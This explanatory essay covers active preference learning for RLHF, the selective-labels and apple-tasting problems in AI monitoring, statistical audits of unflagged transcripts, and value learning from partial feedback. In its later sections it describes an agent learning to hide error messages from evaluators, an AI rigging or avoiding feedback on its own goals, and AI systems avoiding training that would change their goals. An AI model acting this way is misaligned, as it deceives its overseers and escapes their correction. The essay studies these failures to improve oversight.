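Each ensemble member sums the outputs of two networks, a fixed one with random weights and a trainable one. The trainable network learns to compensate for the random one where there are comparisons to learn from. Elsewhere the random networks still differ, so the members disagree. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters, because all its members use the main reward model's features.

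The variance distinguishes disagreement among the members from agreement that raters are split. Suppose four members give probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 that a rater will prefer the first response in one pair, and all four give 0.5 for another pair. The mean is 0.5 in both cases, but the variances are 0.125 and 0. For the second pair, the members agree that raters are evenly split, so one more choice would provide little information. For the first pair, a choice gives evidence about which members to trust. If the members are equally likely hypotheses and the rater picks the first response, Bayes' rule raises the average prediction for that pair from 0.5 to 0.75. The prediction for the other pair stays at 0.5.

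One prompt in the study asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." The rule also avoids lopsided comparisons, because the variance is small when every member predicts the same winner with near certainty.

The program updates the language model with a variant of REINFORCE. The reward is the predicted probability that a response beats its rival, and the baseline is one half. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number, called an affirmative nudge, to every signal. This has the same effect as lowering the baseline, and Chung and colleagues found in their experiments that a lower baseline made learners commit more strongly to whatever they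 sampled. The nudge could therefore narrow the range of candidates over time, although it clearly improved the win rate here.

The full method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues project that with a million choices it would match offline RLHF with a billion.

The method picks pairs by maximum disagreement, much like the rule that did worse in the 2024 experiments. It probably succeeds because the candidates now come from a policy that keeps improving, so poor responses gradually drop out of the pool and the program stops collecting ratings on them.

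### How far the tenfold saving carries over

The tenfold figure compares the full method with offline RLHF, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing pairs well. Part of the gain comes from online collection and the nudge. The online methods also got more training out of each prompt. Offline RLHF updated the language model on one random pair per prompt, while the online methods also used the candidates with the highest and lowest scores. The comparison therefore equalizes the number of labels but not the amount of computation, which is reasonable if labels are the main expense.

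All the ratings in the experiment came from a simulator, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It sampled its choices with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. The learner's assumption about how raters choose was therefore exactly right, which it would not be for people. The same simulator then evaluated the final models. It was much larger than the models trained on its feedback, which makes the test harder, but it used one fixed set of rewards throughout.

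Real raters vary in reliability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes models that multiply the difference in rewards between two responses by a reliability factor for each rater. For a difference of 1, a rater with a factor of 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with a factor of 0.2 does so 55% of the time. The value of a comparison then depends on the rater as well as the pair. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a test on control tasks with crowd-sourced human choices, in which none of the methods did better with actively chosen comparisons than with random ones. The models and tasks were very different from chatbots, so this doesn't refute the DeepMind result, but it is a good reason to repeat that experiment with people.

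The 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve $w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$ to the win rates, where $n$ is the number of choices. For offline RLHF, they extended the curve from the 200,000 choices in the data to a billion, 5,000 times as many. The result is very sensitive to the exponents $b$. For the gain to rise from tenfold at 20,000 choices to 1,000-fold at a million, the exponent for the full method must be about 2.2 times the one for offline RLHF. If the ratio were 1.5, the gain at a million choices would be about 70-fold.

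A more basic limit is that the candidates still come from the policy. With 16 candidates per prompt, the clarifying question from the earlier example would appear about 16 times in 10,000 prompts instead of twice, but a response with a probability of one in a million would still probably never appear. The model also samples each token from only the five most likely, so any response that needs a less likely token at some point has a probability of exactly zero. Raters can't see that response until training on other responses moves the token into the top five.

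The ensemble can also miss a good response that does appear. If all 100 members give it a 10% chance of beating a rival, the variance is zero and raters never see the pair, even if people would prefer that response 90% of the time. The random networks make this agreement less likely where data are scarce, but the members use the same features, so they may all fail to detect the same quality. *Preference learning in shades of gray* also notes that ensembles reduce blind spots without eliminating them.

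A developer can check for such errors by sending raters some pairs chosen at random from the candidates. To cover responses that the policy doesn't write, the developer needs other sources, such as different models or human writers. Kim and colleagues give some theoretical support for choosing pairs more broadly. They design a set of comparisons in advance to cover all the relevant features of responses, mix it with samples from the current policy, and prove that two rounds are enough, even if the reference model covers the best policy poorly. Their proof assumes that the relevant features are known and that the design can include any response, though in practice someone has to think of each response and write it.

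## Estimating what an overseer misses in cases it never reviews

For many overseers, the decision about a case determines whether anyone finds out the truth about it. A judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court. The resulting records have selective labels, meaning they contain the true outcome only for cases that received a particular decision. An AI developer's records have the same gap if people read only the outputs that an automatic filter flags.

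### Bail, loans and job applicants

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) gave the problem its name in *The Selective Labels Problem*, which compares the predictions of algorithms with those of judges and other decision-makers. A court can't see whether a defendant would return unless a judge releases them. Lenders see repayment only on the loans they make, and employers see job performance only for the people they hire.

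Such records can settle only some disagreements between an algorithm and a person. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made small loans. When a loan officer had approved an applicant whom the AI system would have refused, the company could tell who was right from the repayment record. When the officer had refused an applicant whom the system would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record. Suppose the system would approve 600 of 1,000 applicants, and the officers refused 120 of those 600. The share of those 120 who would have defaulted could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and collecting more records of the same kind would not narrow that range.

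The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) point out in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy measured only on observed outcomes may overstate a system's true accuracy.

When people review flagged transcripts (records of what an AI system wrote and did), the flag corresponds to the judge's decision to release. But a court eventually sees the harm that follows from its lenient decisions, and doesn't learn which people it detained needlessly. An overseer doesn't see the problems it failed to flag, and these misses are usually more serious than needless flags.

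### How retraining can confirm a blind spot

Retraining a filter on the reviewed cases can make its model as wrong as it can be. Valdrighi and colleagues show this with a small example, adapted here to lending. One in ten of a lender's applicants has $x = 1$, the rest have $x = -1$, and all of them would repay. The model has one parameter, $\theta$, which can range from 0 to some limit $B$. It predicts repayment with probability $\sigma(\theta x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function used in the Bradley–Terry model, and the lender makes the loan if $\theta x$ is at least zero.

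If the lender could see every applicant's outcome, the average loss would be

$$L_{\text{all}}(\theta) = 0.9\log(1+e^{\theta}) + 0.1\log(1+e^{-\theta})$$

This loss is lowest at $\theta = 0$, where the lender accepts everyone. But if $\theta$ is above zero, the lender refuses all applicants with $x = -1$, so the first term drops out of the loss computed on its data. The remaining loss, $\log(1+e^{-\theta})$, falls as $\theta$ rises, so retraining pushes $\theta$ up to the limit. The table shows the result for $B = 5$.

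| | $\theta = 0$ | $\theta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted repayment if $x = 1$ | 50% | 99.3% |
| Predicted repayment if $x = -1$ | 50% | 0.7% |
| Loss on applicants who got a loan | 0.69 | 0.007 |
| Loss on all applicants | 0.69 | 4.51 |

The retrained model is almost perfect when measured against the lender's own records. It also predicts with near certainty that 90% of applicants would default, although all of those applicants would repay.

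For a filter, making a loan corresponds to sending a transcript to a reviewer, and repayment corresponds to the transcript turning out to be harmful. If a filter flags transcripts in which the AI system deletes log files, and reviewers confirm that most of these are harmful, retraining makes the filter more confident that deleting logs indicates harm. It may also make the filter more confident that transcripts without log deletion are harmless.

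The example is extreme because the model has only one parameter, so raising its prediction for one kind of applicant lowers its prediction for the other. A model with separate parameters would keep its initial prediction for the refused kind, so it would still never correct a mistake there.

### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) formalized the problem of learning from one-sided feedback in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, and published a fuller treatment in 2000. Grant and Leslie (2021), in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, illustrate the problem with a packing plant. Apples arrive one at a time, and a learner decides from each apple's appearance whether to taste it. The learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. Tasting a good apple wastes it, because the plant can no longer sell it, while a bad apple left untasted goes to market. For an overseer,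 tasting an apple corresponds to reading a transcript. Reading a good transcript is a false alarm, and leaving a bad one unread is a miss.

The difficulty depends on which kind of case is rare. Suppose a learner should taste bad apples and skip good ones, and exactly one of many kinds is bad. With full feedback, it needs only one mistake to identify the bad kind. With apple-tasting feedback, it learns only about the apples it tastes, so if it skips everything, it could miss the bad kind every time without noticing. It therefore has to keep tasting apples that are probably good. If instead exactly one kind is good, the learner can taste everything and identify the good kind from its first wasted apple. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) use this pair of problems in *Apple Tasting* to show how much one-sided feedback matters, since the two are equally easy with full feedback. Monitoring an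 AI system that seldom misbehaves resembles the first, harder problem.

Helmbold and colleagues' remedy is to taste some of the apples that the learner would otherwise skip. Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, restate one of their algorithms, called STAP, which tastes such an apple with probability

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+1}{t}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of mistakes so far, and $t$ counts past cases. With $t = 10{,}000$, the probability is 2% after 3 mistakes and 5% after 24. Checks therefore become rarer as experience builds up and more frequent when they uncover mistakes. (Brantley and colleagues let $t$ count only the apples tasted. If it counts every apple that has arrived, the extra tastings over $T$ apples add up to at most about $2\sqrt{(m+1)T}$, where $m$ is the final number of mistakes.)

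Brantley and colleagues used STAP to train a classifier that decides when to consult an expert annotator instead of relying on a simple rule. In some of their tasks, one answer was far more common than the others, and they had to raise the checking rate further to find the rare disagreements between the expert and the rule. An overseer looking for rare misbehaviour should expect to do the same.

Helmbold and colleagues also proved how many mistakes random checking leads to. Take a learner that would make at most $M_+$ false alarms and $M_-$ misses with full feedback. As Raman and colleagues report the result, its apple-tasting version makes at most

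$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$$

mistakes on average over $T$ cases. If $M_+$ is 50 and $M_-$ is 4, the bound is 54 mistakes with full feedback and about 1,315 with apple tasting over 100,000 transcripts. Over 10 million transcripts, it rises to about 12,700 mistakes, but as a share of all cases it falls from 1.3% to 0.13%.

This assumes that some rule in a known set classifies every case correctly. Raman and colleagues prove that, in that case, the number of mistakes over $T$ cases stays bounded, grows as $\sqrt T$ or grows in proportion to $T$, depending on the set. When no rule is perfect, researchers measure regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule in the set. Raman and colleagues show that the lowest achievable regret lies between $\sqrt{LT/8}$ and $3\sqrt{LT\log T}$, where $L$ is the most mistakes that any sequence of cases can force on a learner with full feedback and a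 perfect rule in its set. For $L = 10$ and 100,000 cases, this range runs from about 350 to 10,200, so the bounds are more useful for predicting how regret grows than how large it will be.

In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2024) proved that a learner can do without randomness if some rule is perfect, though the bound grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log T}$. An auditor still has a reason to prefer random checks, because knowing each case's chance of review lets the auditor estimate the total number of misses.

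An overseer with an archive of transcripts can choose the order of the cases, like the learner that Devale and colleagues study. Their November 2026 paper shows that when no rule is perfect, the lowest regret over $n$ cases grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$ or in proportion to $n$. By their criteria, a learner looking for the one bad kind among many still makes about $\sqrt n$ mistakes, even though it can choose the order and a perfect rule exists.

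Grant and Leslie choose what to check by Thompson sampling instead of uniform random checks. They assume that a weighted sum of an item's features determines how likely it is to be bad. In each round, the learner draws one set of weights that is plausible given the evidence so far, and checks the item if that would be the best decision under those weights. This concentrates the checks on items whose status is uncertain, and in simulations it beat existing methods. However, the learner will almost never check the kinds of items it is confident are harmless. If the assumed formula is wrong, this confidence may be wrong too, so it makes sense to keep a minimum rate of uniform random checks.

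How long to keep checking depends on how much the future counts. In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) analyses a lender whose applicants all have the same unknown chance of repaying. If later profits count for less than present ones, the best policy is to lend until the repayment record falls below a cut-off, then stop for good. The lender may stop because of bad luck and never find out. If the lender cares only about long-run average profit, the best policy keeps some chance of making a loan, however bad the record looks.

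### Auditing the transcripts that nobody flagged

The theorems describe a learner that improves over time. An overseer often has a more immediate question, which is how many harmful transcripts the current filter misses. Suppose the filter has processed 100,000 transcripts, with these results:

| | Bad | Fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 198 | 98,802 | 99,000 |

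The reviewers know only the first row. They can use it to compute the filter's precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are bad, as 40%. They can't compute its recall, the share of bad transcripts that it flags, because the first row would be the same whether the filter had missed no bad transcripts or 10,000. The actual recall is 400 out of 598, or 67%.

To estimate how many bad transcripts it missed, the overseer draws 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged transcripts at random and has people read them. On average, they find two bad ones. Each sampled transcript represents 99 unflagged ones, so finding two gives an estimate of 198 misses.

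One audit of this size gives only a rough estimate. After two finds, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 misses to about 714, which corresponds to a recall between 94% and 36%. There is also a 13% chance that the audit finds no misses, in which case up to about 300 could still remain at 95% confidence. This limit comes from the rule of three, by which no finds in $n$ random cases puts the miss rate below about $3/n$. Here that rate is 0.3%, or about 300 of the 99,000 cases. The reviewers would still learn that recall is probably above 57%.

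The precision of the estimate depends on how many bad transcripts the audit finds. The audit has to find around 25 to get a standard error of about 20% of the estimate. That takes about 12,500 random transcripts, more than twelve times as many as the filter flagged.

The auditor can do better by using the filter's scores to choose which transcripts to review. Suppose 9,000 of the unflagged transcripts have middling scores and contain 150 of the misses, while the other 90,000 have low scores and contain 48. The table compares three ways to allocate 1,000 reviews.

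| Reviews of middling scores | Reviews of low scores | Each stands for | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 909 | 99 and 99 | 140 |
| 500 | 500 | 18 and 180 | 106 |
| 900 | 100 | 10 and 900 | 211 |

Splitting the reviews evenly between the suspicious group and the rest works better than uniform sampling, but putting nearly all of them into the suspicious group works worse. Reviewing mostly suspicious transcripts will probably find about 15 bad ones, but it has only a 5% chance of finding any of the 48 with low scores, and a single such find adds 900 to the estimate. The developer would also learn more from those 48 than from the other bad transcripts about what the filter fails to detect.

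An audit also relies on the reviewers' accuracy, which matters more when bad cases are rare. If an audit of 1,000 transcripts correctly flags two as bad, a reviewer who wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 500 will add about two more and double the estimate. A reviewer who sees only part of a case may make the opposite error and pass a bad transcript. It's therefore worth having a second person check every flagged transcript and some of those the first reviewer passed.

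### Weighting each case by its chance of review

The arithmetic of the audit is a simple case of inverse-propensity weighting. Let $e_i$ be the probability that someone reviews case $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the case is bad and 0 otherwise. The estimated number of bad cases is

$$\hat B = \sum_{i \text{ reviewed}} \frac{y_i}{e_i}$$

A bad case adds $1/e_i$ to the sum with probability $e_i$, so on average it adds one. In the uniform audit, flagged transcripts have $e_i = 1$ and unflagged ones have $e_i = 1/99$. If the audit finds two bad transcripts, the estimate is $400 + 2\times 99 = 598$. A developer can also use these weights to retrain the filter, so that an audited transcript counts 99 times as much as a flagged one. This corrects the bias on average, but it makes training depend heavily on a few examples.

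In an audit, the overseer sets the selection probabilities, but an analyst working from records of past decisions has to estimate them from the recorded features. If judges also respond to something nobody wrote down, such as how a defendant behaves in court, the estimated weights will generally be wrong.

The method fails altogether for cases with no chance of review. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If no judge ever releases such a defendant, there is no outcome to weight. Likewise, if 100 of the 198 missed transcripts come from a tool whose activity never reaches the audit, the estimate will settle around 498 bad transcripts instead of 598, and the gap can't be detected from the reviewed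 data.

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling such gaps with the experts' judgement. They first train a model to predict what the experts decide. When the predicted chance of a decision that would reveal the outcome is below 5%, they record the experts' implied prediction as if it were the outcome. They tested this on records from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The records show what later happened to a child only if staff decided to investigate.

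With the real outcomes, the change made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because the staff dismissed few referrals so consistently. The researchers then built a partly artificial version of the data in which the experts correctly dismissed many more. A model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on the dismissed referrals, but this didn't show in its results on the observed cases.

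The method assumes that experts are right when they agree. This is reasonable for experienced staff, but it would be circular for a filter under audit, because the auditor wants to test the filter's confident dismissals.

Valdrighi and colleagues take a more cautious approach and train against the worst case. Suppose the developer knows only that an unreviewed case with features $x$ is bad with a probability between $l(x)$ and $u(x)$. Their method replaces the missing label with an upper bound on the loss over that range. They prove that one round of retraining then lands within a fixed distance of where it would have landed with every label. For a model that adds up weighted features, the distance is at most proportional to

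$$\mathbb E\big[(1-O)\,(u(X)-l(X))\big]$$

where $O$ is 1 for reviewed cases and 0 for the rest. With no knowledge, the range is 0 to 1, and in the transcript example this quantity is 0.99. An audit that found nothing would narrow the range to 0.3% and bring the quantity down to about 0.003, if the limit held for every kind of transcript. A single random audit establishes it only for the average, so a small category could still be much worse.

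### Reviewers with different thresholds

Past decisions reveal more when several people made them by different standards. Lakkaraju and colleagues use this in a method called contraction. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random. Out of every 1,000 defendants, a lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 fail to return, and a strict judge releases 700, of whom 100 fail to return. To test an algorithm, the analyst takes the 900 whom the lenient judge released and removes the 200 that the algorithm considers riskiest. If 70 of the remaining 700 failed to return, the algorithm does better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The analyst knows the outcomes for all 700 because the lenient judge released them. But the method can only test policies stricter than the lenient judge's, so it provides no information about the 100 defendants whom that judge detained.

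An AI developer can set up the same comparison by assigning transcripts at random to two filters. Suppose that out of every 100,000 transcripts, filter A sends 1,000 to reviewers, who find 400 bad ones. Filter B has a lower threshold and sends 5,000, of which 520 are bad. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so filter A must miss at least about 120 bad transcripts. The comparison gives no useful upper limit, because all 95,000 transcripts that filter B left out could be bad.

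Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when such data give an exact answer. With two filters and no other information, their formula for the overall share of bad cases reduces to

$$\frac{520-400}{5{,}000-1{,}000} = 3\%$$

This is the share of bad cases among the additional transcripts that filter B sends for review. It equals the overall share only if a transcript's chance of being bad is unrelated to how much the choice of filter affects its chance of review. This condition fails here because the additional transcripts are the most suspicious of those that filter A passed. The formula gives 3,000 bad transcripts per 100,000, about five times the true number. Comparing only transcripts with similar features can reduce this error, but Chen and colleagues consider the assumption too strong in general and derive upper and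 lower limits for when it does not hold.

D'Amour explains a method for tightening such limits that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2025. It compares an untested algorithm with two live decision systems in a randomised trial. An earlier heuristic used only the more lenient system's records. The new method treats good and bad outcomes separately, and for each kind it uses the records of whichever system revealed more.

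More reviewers with lower thresholds would narrow the limits further. In the extreme case, a reviewer reads every transcript in a randomly assigned batch, which is a random audit.

### What AI companies' monitoring figures reveal

AI companies now use filters of this kind on their own models' work. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months and sent about 1,000 conversations with moderate-severity alerts to human reviewers. Many of these conversations came from deliberate tests by staff. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately.

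The comparison with employees' reports gives some evidence about recall, because the reports came from outside the monitor. If there had been 20 reports and the monitor had caught them all, its recall on that kind of case would probably be above 86%. But employees report what they notice, and misbehaviour that is obvious to a person is probably easier for a monitor to catch too. Deliberate tests have a similar limit, since they measure recall only for the kinds of misbehaviour the testers thought of.

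At Anthropic, a second stage removes false alarms and passes about 50 agent sessions a week to researchers, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report. The second stage saves a lot of reading, but it can also discard bad sessions. If each stage kept 80% of the bad sessions that reached it, 64% would reach a person. According to the post, monitoring also doesn't cover all agent use. A random audit of monitored sessions could never select the unmonitored ones, so weighting could not correct for their absence.

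A random sample can show what a search missed only if it includes cases the search didn't flag. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a later search of those chats with the model Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Since the 30 were apparently among the flagged transcripts, they help show how often the search raised false alarms, but not what it missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a larger search whose first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Estimating what that stage missed would likewise require a random sample of the other 98%.

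Very rare events are hard to detect even with a well-designed sample. If 10 million sessions include 10 that are seriously harmful, an auditor would have to read about 2.6 million randomly chosen sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one. People can't read that many, but a slower and more capable model might, with people checking what it flags and a random sample of what it passes. This adds another filter that will also miss some cases, and if the two models had similar training, they may well miss the same ones.

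## Learning human values from selectively gathered feedback

A random audit can find bad transcripts that a filter missed, but only if the reviewers already know what counts as bad. A system that learns values from people has to learn that standard from their judgements, and people judge only situations that came up and they noticed. Many sets of values can fit those judgements perfectly.

### Two value functions that the feedback cannot separate

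Take an assistant that runs errands online. A value function gives each outcome a number, and here are two candidates for what its users want:

| Outcome | Value function 1 | Value function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errand left undone | 0 | 0 |
| Errand done | 1 | 1 |
| Errand done under a false name | 1 | −4 |

So far, no errand has required a false name, so users have judged only the first two outcomes. The two value functions predict these judgements equally well, so a learner that initially assigns the functions equal probability will still do so after a million comparisons.

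Then an errand comes up that the assistant can finish only under a false name. If it acts on value function 1, it uses the name, but it won't find out that users object unless one of them notices. If it acts on value function 2, it leaves the errand undone and gets the usual rating for that. If users actually mind only a little, so that the outcome is worth 0.5 to them, an assistant acting on value function 2 loses 0.5 on every such errand and never finds out how little they mind. The learner's own behaviour therefore determines which differences between value functions get tested.

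When a reward model lacks data on some response, a developer can often write that response and show it to a rater. Judgements are harder to get on things that evaluators can't see, people have learned to avoid, or nobody can safely try.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse RLHF with evaluators who see a log of the agent's work and not the work itself. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a sequence of events $s$, and let $O(s)$ be what the evaluator sees of it. The evaluator forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ about what happened and judges by the average value under that belief:

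$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

Ordinary RLHF takes these judgements at face value, so it trains the agent to maximise $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$.

In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages so that a failed attempt leaves no trace in the log, but a hidden failure subtracts a further $r$. When the log shows only the drivers, the evaluator assigns probability $p_H$ to a hidden failure and $1 - p_H$ to the agent having stopped after the drivers.

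A visible failure scores $1-5=-4$. A hidden one is really worth $-4-r$, but the evaluator gives it $1-p_H(5+r)$ on average. Hiding errors therefore pays if

$$1-p_H(5+r) > -4, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p_H < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r=1$, hiding remains advantageous unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure of a cover-up. The table uses $r=1$, $p_H=0.5$ and a 50% chance that the installation works.

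| Agent's choice | True average value | Value as judged |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

With these probabilities and a simulated evaluator, the agent learned to hide its errors. A more suspicious evaluator causes a different problem. If $p_H$ is 0.9 and the installation works only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers. But stopping looks so much like a cover-up that the evaluator scores it −4.4. The agent instead learns to attempt the installation with full logging, which is worth −2.5 on average, only because the full log shows the evaluator that no errors were hidden.

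Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, and they prove that at least one must occur whenever RLHF picks a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is. The proof is short. Let $J$ be a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its value as judged. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the evaluator overrates what the policy does, and $E^-$ the average amount by which the evaluator underrates it. Then

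$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

The policy that RLHF picks has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy, so the left side is larger for it, and its $E^+$ must be higher or its $E^-$ lower. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and logs that always show the same thing for the same events.

Even if the developer knows exactly what evaluators see and believe, and corrects for it, some value functions may still be impossible to tell apart. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's choices depend only on an average of the values of the two cases. If the evaluator considers the cases equally likely, a value of 11 for each leads to the same choices as a value of 1 without suppression and 21 with it. A learner that settled on the second pair would suppress error messages even with a perfect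 model of the evaluator. In general, feedback cannot rule out any change to $G$ that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, provided that some assignment of rewards to states could produce it.

In four small simulations where ordinary RLHF chose a bad policy, the correction led to the best policy in three, one of them by luck, and failed in the fourth because of this ambiguity. Using the correction with real evaluators would also require finding out what they believe. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about those beliefs do little damage, but only where no ambiguity remains.

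### The hot stove effect

People's own experience is selective too. Mark Twain wrote of a cat that sat on a hot stove lid and would never sit on one again, not even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the hot stove effect after this cat. Learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, particularly risky and new ones.

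The bias can be large. Suppose an activity turns out well 60% of the time and badly 40% of the time, with gains and losses of equal size, and people quit permanently once their bad experiences outnumber their good ones. The activity is worthwhile on average, but by a standard result on random walks, $0.4/0.6$, or two-thirds, of the people who try it eventually quit. Nobody would quit an activity with a small but certain gain. A survey would find that most people who had tried the risky activity thought it was bad, and a system trained on their ratings would steer others away from it.

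Denrell and March find that slower or less precise learning weakens the bias but increases losses from bad activities. If people in the example give up only when bad experiences outnumber good ones by three, the share who give up falls to 30%. But if an activity goes well only 40% of the time, they lose three units before they stop instead of one. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the theory to people who do less of what they think is inferior but don't stop entirely.

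Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, observed the effect in a computer game. Eighty-eight students had to survive in a world of beans that differed in shape and number of speckles. Some beans gave energy and others took it away, and players could find out which only by eating them. After seeing 36 beans three times each, the players classified 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones. Eating a bad bean corrected a player's belief that it was good, but players avoided the good beans they thought were bad, so those mistakes went uncorrected.

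Another possible explanation is that people pay more attention to bad outcomes. A second experiment, with 208 students, tested this by telling half the players what each rejected bean would have done. The gap between good and bad beans disappeared in that group but remained in the other. In a later experiment, Fazio and colleagues got players to try more beans by making good beans add 10 points and bad ones take away only 2. The gap was smaller than when good beans added 2 points and bad ones took away 10.

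However, full feedback did not remove every bias. In the first experiment, players called 61% of new beans bad when the beans looked equally similar to a known good bean and a known bad one. A similar bias towards "bad" appeared in the second experiment and was no weaker among players who had seen every outcome. Beans are much simpler than moral questions, but if people have the same bias on both, they will judge unfamiliar situations too harshly even when they know familiar ones completely.

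Further exposure doesn't always help either. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay on how a future AI system might acquire its motives, discusses "trapped priors", which are reactions that confirm themselves. Someone frightened by the mere idea of a spider may stay just as afraid after thousands of encounters with harmless ones.

### A learner that gains by not asking

A learner may also have a reason to keep a gap in its feedback open, whereas nobody intended the gaps described so far. Stuart Armstrong's post *Learning and manipulating learning* begins with an AI system that is to adopt one goal if a coin shows heads when the system last looks and another if it shows tails, but that can turn the coin over first. The system is therefore choosing its own goal, even though it formally has a prior and updates on evidence.

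In a less obvious example, an AI system has to find out whether people want cake or death. It can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. The rule is that it must first work out which guard is honest and then treat that guard's answer as settled. Until then, it stays at 50% for each goal. Suppose the system could earn 1 if the goal is cake and 10 if it is death, because death is easier to supply. It has identified the honest guard and is 90% sure that the answer will be "cake". Then

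$$\text{ask: } 0.9\times1 + 0.1\times10 = 1.9, \qquad \text{never ask: } 0.5\times10 = 5$$

The system does better by walking away. If it were powerful enough, it could do even better by forcing the guard to say "death".

The flaw is that the system can predict the answer, but its official uncertainty about the goal ignores the prediction. Armstrong calls a learning process unriggable if the system's actions can't change the average of its future beliefs about the goal. Under such a process, a system that expects "cake" with 90% probability must already give cake 90%. Never asking then earns at most $0.1\times10 = 1$, and asking earns 1.9. More generally, free information can't lower the expected reward under an unriggable process, because the system can choose its action after hearing the answer:

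$$\max_a \mathbb E\big[R(a)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb E_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_a \mathbb E\big[R(a)\mid \text{answer}\big]\Big]$$

A rule can be made unriggable by basing the goal on what the honest guard would have said if the system had asked immediately. A comment on the post points out that being unriggable guarantees little. A system that is certain from the start that its goal is to make its teacher smile is unriggable, because nothing it does will change that belief, but it would still have a reason to drug the teacher.

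*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes another way to avoid feedback, called deliberate incomplete exploration. Someone may refuse to try cigarettes because they don't want to start craving them. Likewise, an AI system that understands its own training may avoid situations that would change its goals. This is desirable if its current goals are good, but dangerous if they are bad. According to the essay, we should expect this by default from systems that care about the distant future, but it isn't inevitable, since people often welcome changes in what they want.

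### Rating invented situations

Exploration can't safely supply the missing feedback if a single trial could do permanent harm. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell from its experience which is which, so it needs information from another source.

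One source of feedback is people's opinions of situations that have never happened. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses the trolley problem as an example. A train is heading towards $m$ people, and the driver can divert it onto a track with $n$ people. One candidate value function minimises the number harmed, while the other forbids diverting the train towards anyone. They agree if either track is empty or $m$ is smaller than $n$, but disagree if $m > n > 0$. That seldom happens, so it makes sense to ask people about those cases.

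Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

1. The system explores at random and learns a model of how its environment behaves.
2. It uses the model to invent a trajectory $\tau$, a sequence of states and actions, that maximises $J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$. Here $J$ measures how useful a rating would be, $p$ is the model's probability for the trajectory, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the trajectory must be.
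3. A user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The system retrains an ensemble of reward models on the labels and repeats the process from step 2.
5. When the reward models stop changing, an agent uses them to plan its actions.

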